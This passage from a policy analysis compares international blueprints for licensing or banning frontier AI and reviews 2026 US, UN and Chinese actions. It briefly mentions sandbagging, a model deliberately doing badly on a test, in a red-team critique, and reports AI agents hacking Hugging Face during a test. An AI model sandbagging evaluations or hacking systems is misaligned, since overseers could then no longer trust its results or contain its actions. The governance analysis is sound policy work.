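| Miotti, compute-cap treaty | Banned | Banned | Regulated, or banned as human-level AI (?) |
| TAISC | Banned | Reserved | Reserved |
| ControlAI plan (licensing brief) | Licensed or banned (?) | No training licence, but perhaps banned (?) | No training licence, but perhaps banned (?) |
| Aguirre–FLI scheme | Licensed | Licensed | Licensed |
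| Conditional treaty, with a threshold of 10^25 | Audited | Free | Free |
| MIRI agreement | Banned | Banned | Licensed, if it uses approved methods |

At a tenth of the compute, three outcomes would change. Under TAISC, the joint laboratory would then be allowed to build the agent, but companies still would not. ControlAI's regulator could no longer examine the company's plan before training, and would have to rely on the bans and on whatever the data centre's operator reported. The outcome would change most under the Conditional treaty, which would no longer require audits unless the institutes had already lowered the threshold.

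The other three outcomes stay the same. The agent remains illegal under Miotti's treaty and the MIRI agreement because a tenfold saving still leaves it above their caps, though a second tenfold saving would bring it below them. Under the Aguirre–FLI scheme, the agent stays in RT-3 at any size because it is still autonomous, general and intelligent.

How the company reduced the compute also matters under the Aguirre–FLI scheme. If the lower-compute agent learned from the original agent's answers, it inherits the original's compute. Its total is then 8.8×10^25 FLOP, so the scheme counts no saving, though the agent's tier doesn't change. If the agent learned from the giant model instead, its total would exceed 2×10^27 FLOP and it would be illegal. According to an appendix to *Keep the Future Human*, the inheritance stops where a person has significantly changed the material. A company could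 therefore try to escape the rule by paying editors to rewrite the giant model's answers, and a regulator would have to decide how much rewriting was enough.

Once the agent's compute falls below the cap, the MIRI agreement still restricts which methods the company can use. In a forum post, the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains that companies could keep using algorithms from before the agreement, while the use of a later one would reveal that somebody had broken the research ban. The agent could therefore be legal if the company's saving came from an algorithm already known when the agreement took effect, but the company couldn't use a newer algorithm in a declared run. The institute expected any such agreement to take one or two years, during which algorithms would keep improving. It admits it is gambling that the methods known by then would not be enough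 to build superintelligence below the cap.

Across the four projects, the schemes are strict about different things. TAISC restricts who may own anything beyond a small model. The MIRI agreement restricts large training runs and new methods, but permits a capable system that needs neither. ControlAI's bans and the Aguirre–FLI tiers are based on what a system can do, so they are harder to escape through efficiency, but they depend on proper testing. Miotti's treaty restricts both size and ability, which makes it the hardest of the six for a general system to satisfy. The Conditional treaty has strict evidence requirements, but only for projects large enough for the auditors to see.

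A reader of the institute's post suggested planning for the possibility that superintelligence takes only 10^20 FLOP, or about 27 hours on a single H100. None of the six schemes has a compute threshold low enough to cover such a run. Miotti's treaty and ControlAI's brief would still forbid the result, and the Aguirre–FLI scheme would require approval, but none of these three gives officials a practical way to find out that the run had started.

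## Could any of these schemes be adopted?

No government is close to adopting a whole blueprint, and some of the drafters admit it. Scher and colleagues think the MIRI agreement would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if governments put it into force today. They add that the political will doesn't exist, and that delay could make the agreement less effective as AI advances. Aguirre judged that the ControlAI plan would need more political will than his own scheme in *Keep the Future Human*. That seems right at least for the first step, since his plan starts with one government asking companies to pause, while ControlAI's starts with laws in many countries to prevent superintelligence for 20 years.

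A disaster might create the political will to adopt one of these schemes. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published by the British think tank Chatham House in March 2026, argues that rapid progress towards global governance may become feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too great to ignore. The next six months partly tested this claim. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, which had unusual hacking abilities, and over the summer AI agents hacked Hugging Face during a test run by OpenAI. The American government responded by taking control of who could use the newest models. The international response was a declaration and many speeches. These events were apparently enough to make one powerful government act, but not to start negotiations on a treaty.

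### Why would a country sign?

In June 2025 Apart Research, which runs short research competitions on AI safety, invited people to find weak points in *A Narrow Path*. Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* includes the summary of one entry, by Gideon Daniel Giftson T, who argued that states would need more incentives to sign and that the licensing framework was inequitable. He also criticised vague definitions, technically unsound rules about what AI systems can do, and a lack of planning for rare, extreme events. A reviewer called the analysis thoughtful and singled out its points about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and the lack of incentives. These are one entrant's views, but the complaints about incentives and inequity apply to most of the blueprints.

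Any licence that demands expensive evidence is hard to make fair. Under ControlAI's brief, a company must prepare a detailed plan for reducing risks before a large training run, which is a minor cost for OpenAI but a serious one for a first-time applicant in Nairobi. A ban at the top tier would also tend to preserve the lead of the countries that already have the strongest models.

Giftson's remedies would give countries that had little reason to sign the original plan even less reason to sign. They include supervision that begins when factories make the chips, and a moratorium on general AI systems until the tools for analysing them catch up. Giftson concedes that even these measures would not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence.

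In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the MIRI agreement, Scher accepts that AI promises larger gains than the technologies that earlier treaties restricted. But he argues that a superintelligence with the wrong aims, unlike a nuclear weapon, would give its owner no advantage over opponents because it would kill everyone, including its owner, so a government that understood this would have no reason to want one.

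How far this argument goes depends on how likely a government thinks it is to lose control. Suppose it values a superintelligence that obeys it at 1, a halt at 0 and a loss of control at −100. If p is the chance of losing control, building the system is worth

(1 − p) − 100p = 1 − 101p,

which is positive only when p is below about 1 percent. If the government counts the disaster as merely ten times as bad as success is good, building looks worthwhile up to about 9 percent. The numbers are invented, but they locate the disagreement. Two governments with the same values could reach opposite decisions because one believed Bengio and the other believed Narayanan and Kapoor.

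The calculation also assumes that a country's restraint would prevent the disaster. Restraint would not prevent it if a rival built the system anyway, which is why the MIRI agreement includes such extensive verification measures.

Drafters could offer more tangible rewards. China still struggles to make the most advanced chips in large numbers, so a treaty could offer it chips in exchange for accepting inspections. This leverage will shrink as Chinese factories improve, and a country that joined for the chips might leave once it could make its own. *A Narrow Path* doesn't address the problem of countries leaving until its second phase, after the first restrictions are in place. It would be safer to offer members rewards from the beginning, such as early access to tested models and a real say in any joint project.

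### Regulators under a one-party government

ControlAI wants independent national regulators with the power to withdraw licences, shut down projects and pursue criminal charges. This conflicts with China's constitutional order, in which regulators work under the direction of the Communist Party. A Chinese official might be able to discipline a small company, but would find it much harder to close a laboratory that the national leadership was counting on.

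Local governments could also weaken enforcement. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected local factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling air monitors. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. A city that hosts a leading AI laboratory would have the same reasons to overlook violations, since the laboratory brings investment and prestige.

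The best reply is that a treaty doesn't need independent regulators if outsiders can check the results. China's nuclear regulators are not independent either, yet they have a good reputation for competence, and the IAEA inspects some Chinese civilian plants under a voluntary agreement. The precedent is limited because China chooses which plants to offer for inspection. Still, it suggests that drafters should ask for competent staff, open records and foreign inspectors, and worry less about whether the regulator can defy its own government.

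On this point the MIRI agreement is better designed than the ControlAI plan. It relies on American and Chinese inspectors at the same site, so neither country has to trust the other's regulator. The Aguirre–FLI scheme and the Conditional treaty are more open to the objection, because the home country's officials would usually make the decision under both. The objection applies to China and also to the United States, as events there showed in the summer of 2026.

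### An American licence without a licensing law

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave security agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. The agencies would develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the head of the National Security Agency would decide which models could hack well enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether an unfinished model was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the two would choose together.

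An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The signed text also states that the section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the government imposed mandatory controls. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) describes a 12 June directive that suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not block only foreign nationals, so it disabled both models for all customers. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the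 controls on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns.

OpenAI was next, releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes this sequence of events and concludes that the government now decides when companies may release their strongest models, without explicit authority from Congress.

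This criticism of a Republican president comes from a left-leaning think tank, but a critic from the other side reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* is a late-June essay by someone who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House and was about to join OpenAI. It describes the order as having created involuntary licensing in which nobody, including the administration, knew what an applicant had to do.

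In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy explains how a voluntary framework can become compulsory. A company can find out whether its model is covered only by taking part, because the benchmark is secret. Taking part also brings a commercial advantage, since the government helps choose the first users. A company could still decline and make the framework irrelevant, but Reddy thinks this is unlikely after what happened to Anthropic.

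The export controls worked like withdrawing a licence, and OpenAI waited for something much like being granted one. The comparison is weaker for OpenAI because no law required it to wait. The company agreed to a request, though it had seen a competitor lose its two best products two weeks earlier.

The essay also predicted that the government would refuse every general release until it had a safety standard, but the administration cleared Fable 5 within days and GPT-5.6 within two weeks, before it had finished its framework. Still, approval without a known standard is only a small improvement for a company planning its next model. The essay points out that developers recover a large part of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, so even a short delay is expensive.

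The administration finished the framework in August but kept it secret. It had not published the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed outsiders' unanswered questions about it in *The Many Open Questions*. One was whether a company that takes part may still share its model with foreign governments. This matters for the Conditional treaty because its safety institutes would need that kind of access.

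Some details leaked. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said the policy would not apply to models with downloadable weights. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out when it previewed the text, so mostly large companies know the rules. Licensing often favours large firms, and keeping the rules secret increases their advantage.

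By the counting rule used for the blueprints, the American framework has two tiers, covered models and all others. It would treat the four invented projects unlike any of the blueprints:

- The protein model would be free, because the benchmark measures only hacking.
- The open model would be free because anyone can download it. Most drafters would consider this backwards, since nobody can recall published weights.
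- The agent would probably be covered if it were good at finding flaws in software.
- The company could train the giant model without telling anyone. The framework would matter only if the company asked about the model or wanted to release it.

The framework is therefore a long way from a blueprint, even if it works as licensing. But it shows that an American government can stop the release of a frontier model with a single directive. The rest of the world lost access too, without any say in the decision. Reddy expects this to strengthen other countries' interest in AI that Washington cannot switch off. They might want an international licensing body in which they had a vote, or they might prefer to build their own models, which would give the body more developers to control.

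### What Congress might do instead

Most of the American alternatives would limit the government as well as developers. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to pass clear rules for frontier models, including a temporary power to restrict a model. A president who used that power would have to disclose the decision and defend it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. The think tank fears that without such limits a president could favour a company he had invested in, or give one political party early access to a new model before an election.

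Anthropic's own proposal would leave the government with less power than that. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence under the bill, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This reverses the burden of proof in a safety case, so a developer with inconclusive evidence could go ahead under Anthropic's bill but would be refused under the Aguirre–FLI scheme.

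*What Should Be Done* proposes that the government license private auditors to check whether each company follows its own safety framework and how it uses AI to build better AI. Two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, have included a very similar proposal in a discussion draft. Private bodies could pay technical experts more than a government agency can, and foreign governments might trust them more than they would trust the US government. The essay concedes that companies would at first be checked against rules they had written themselves.

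The same essay raises an objection to tiers in general. A company produces many models, and in future a model's weights might change daily or differ from user to user. Models below any given threshold also become more capable as algorithms improve. The essay therefore argues for regulating the company instead of the model. If this is right, most of the blueprints assign tiers to the wrong thing. A drafter could adapt by giving each company the tier of its most dangerous system, and Trager and colleagues already suggest licences for firms. This would reduce the problem, but somebody would still have to judge how dangerous that system was.

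*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), another American proposal, comes closer to the blueprints. Federal agencies would publish hazard levels for AI within six months, with stricter safeguards at each higher level, as there are for nuclear sites and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models, and check the safeguards during development. The proposal is purely national and mentions neither a compute cap nor a forbidden level.

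California, New York and Illinois have gone further than Congress by passing laws that require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, but none of these laws requires a developer to wait for permission.

### Beijing and the United Nations

In July 2025 China became the first major power to formally propose a global institution for AI, according to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog. The blog compares the need for such an institution to the need that led to the IAEA, and raises the question of what form it should take, which is what the blueprints disagree on most. An institution could license training runs, certify countries or only hold conferences, so China's proposal is not an endorsement of any of the blueprints.

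China and the United States have agreed to talk about AI safety through a channel they planned in September 2026, and in November Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on the subject. The governments could use the channel to warn each other about an accident or a stolen model, but it commits neither side to a limit. The MIRI agreement would go much further, requiring them to share a veto and admit each other's inspectors to their data centres.

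AI dominated discussion at the United Nations in the last full week of September. Aguirre (2026) recounts the main events in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. On the Monday, the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", and Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. On the Tuesday, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and President Macron of France and President Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls. US President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

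The heads of OpenAI (Altman), Anthropic (Amodei) and Hugging Face (Clément Delangue) briefed the Security Council on the Wednesday. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Those requests match the lighter duties in the blueprints. Bengio went further and asked the council for licensing, but no permanent member has taken up the request.

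Aguirre responded by calling on every country to license both the development and the release of AI systems at once, and to bar companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements from its market. A country can bar companies without a treaty. If Finland alone threatened to do so, it would have little effect, but a large group of countries acting together might change what a company builds.

In the same week, ministers and UN officials at a forum co-sponsored by six governments asked states to start negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons in November. Countries had discussed that subject, which is much narrower than frontier AI, at the UN for more than a decade, and the request was still only to begin negotiating.

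Lawyers have started to prepare for a similar effort on frontier AI. Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that the technology leaders' own warnings make international legal work urgent. In November, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited.

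Some constraints are easier to verify than others. Inspectors can count chips, and a company can report an incident. Auditing whether a powerful model is trustworthy is harder, as METR found when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. A treaty that began with the verifiable constraints would resemble the Conditional treaty's security audits or the MIRI agreement's chip register more than a scheme based on judgments of risk.

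### Which parts have a government behind them?

The elements of the blueprints vary much more in their prospects than the blueprints do as wholes.

| Element | Nearest existing practice in December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | State laws in California, New York and Illinois | A common international rule |
| Compute threshold for extra duties | 10^25 FLOP in the EU, 10^26 in California | Agreement on one figure |
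| Testing before release | The American framework | Published criteria, and access for other countries |
| Permission before release | American decisions on three models in June and July | A law, an appeal and an international standard |
| Hazard levels with rising safeguards | Companies' own safety frameworks | A government that has adopted a common scale |
| Permission before training | None | Nearly everything |
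| Compute cap or joint laboratory | None | A major government in favour |
| Foreign inspectors in data centres | None | Trust between the United States and China |

The items in the first three rows could develop into a treaty without any government having to give up much. The Conditional treaty by Scholefield and colleagues requires the least beyond them, partly because several countries already have the safety institutes it needs.

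But its American partner is in poor condition. *What Should Be Done* reports that officials dismissed the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the American AI safety institute, within days of the appointment. The center's staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis over Mythos. The executive order gave the decisive tests to the National Security Agency, which is well suited to studying hacking but, as an intelligence agency, is among the bodies least likely to show its methods to Chinese colleagues.

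The schemes in the lower rows face political obstacles that better drafting would not remove. In the United States, a formal treaty requires the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and the president opposes the idea. Several legislators have introduced bills to ban superintelligence, but these bills are not government policy. No major government has publicly backed a compute cap, and none has offered to close its companies' frontier projects in favour of a joint laboratory.

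The Aguirre–FLI scheme has an advantage here because its first step, an American request to stop the largest training runs, doesn't depend on other countries. Such a request seemed improbable in early 2025, under an administration committed to winning the AI race. In June 2026 the same administration made two of the world's strongest models unavailable for more than two weeks, on the national security grounds that Aguirre had suggested for the request. It acted on finished models rather than training runs, and it did not invite anyone else to join.
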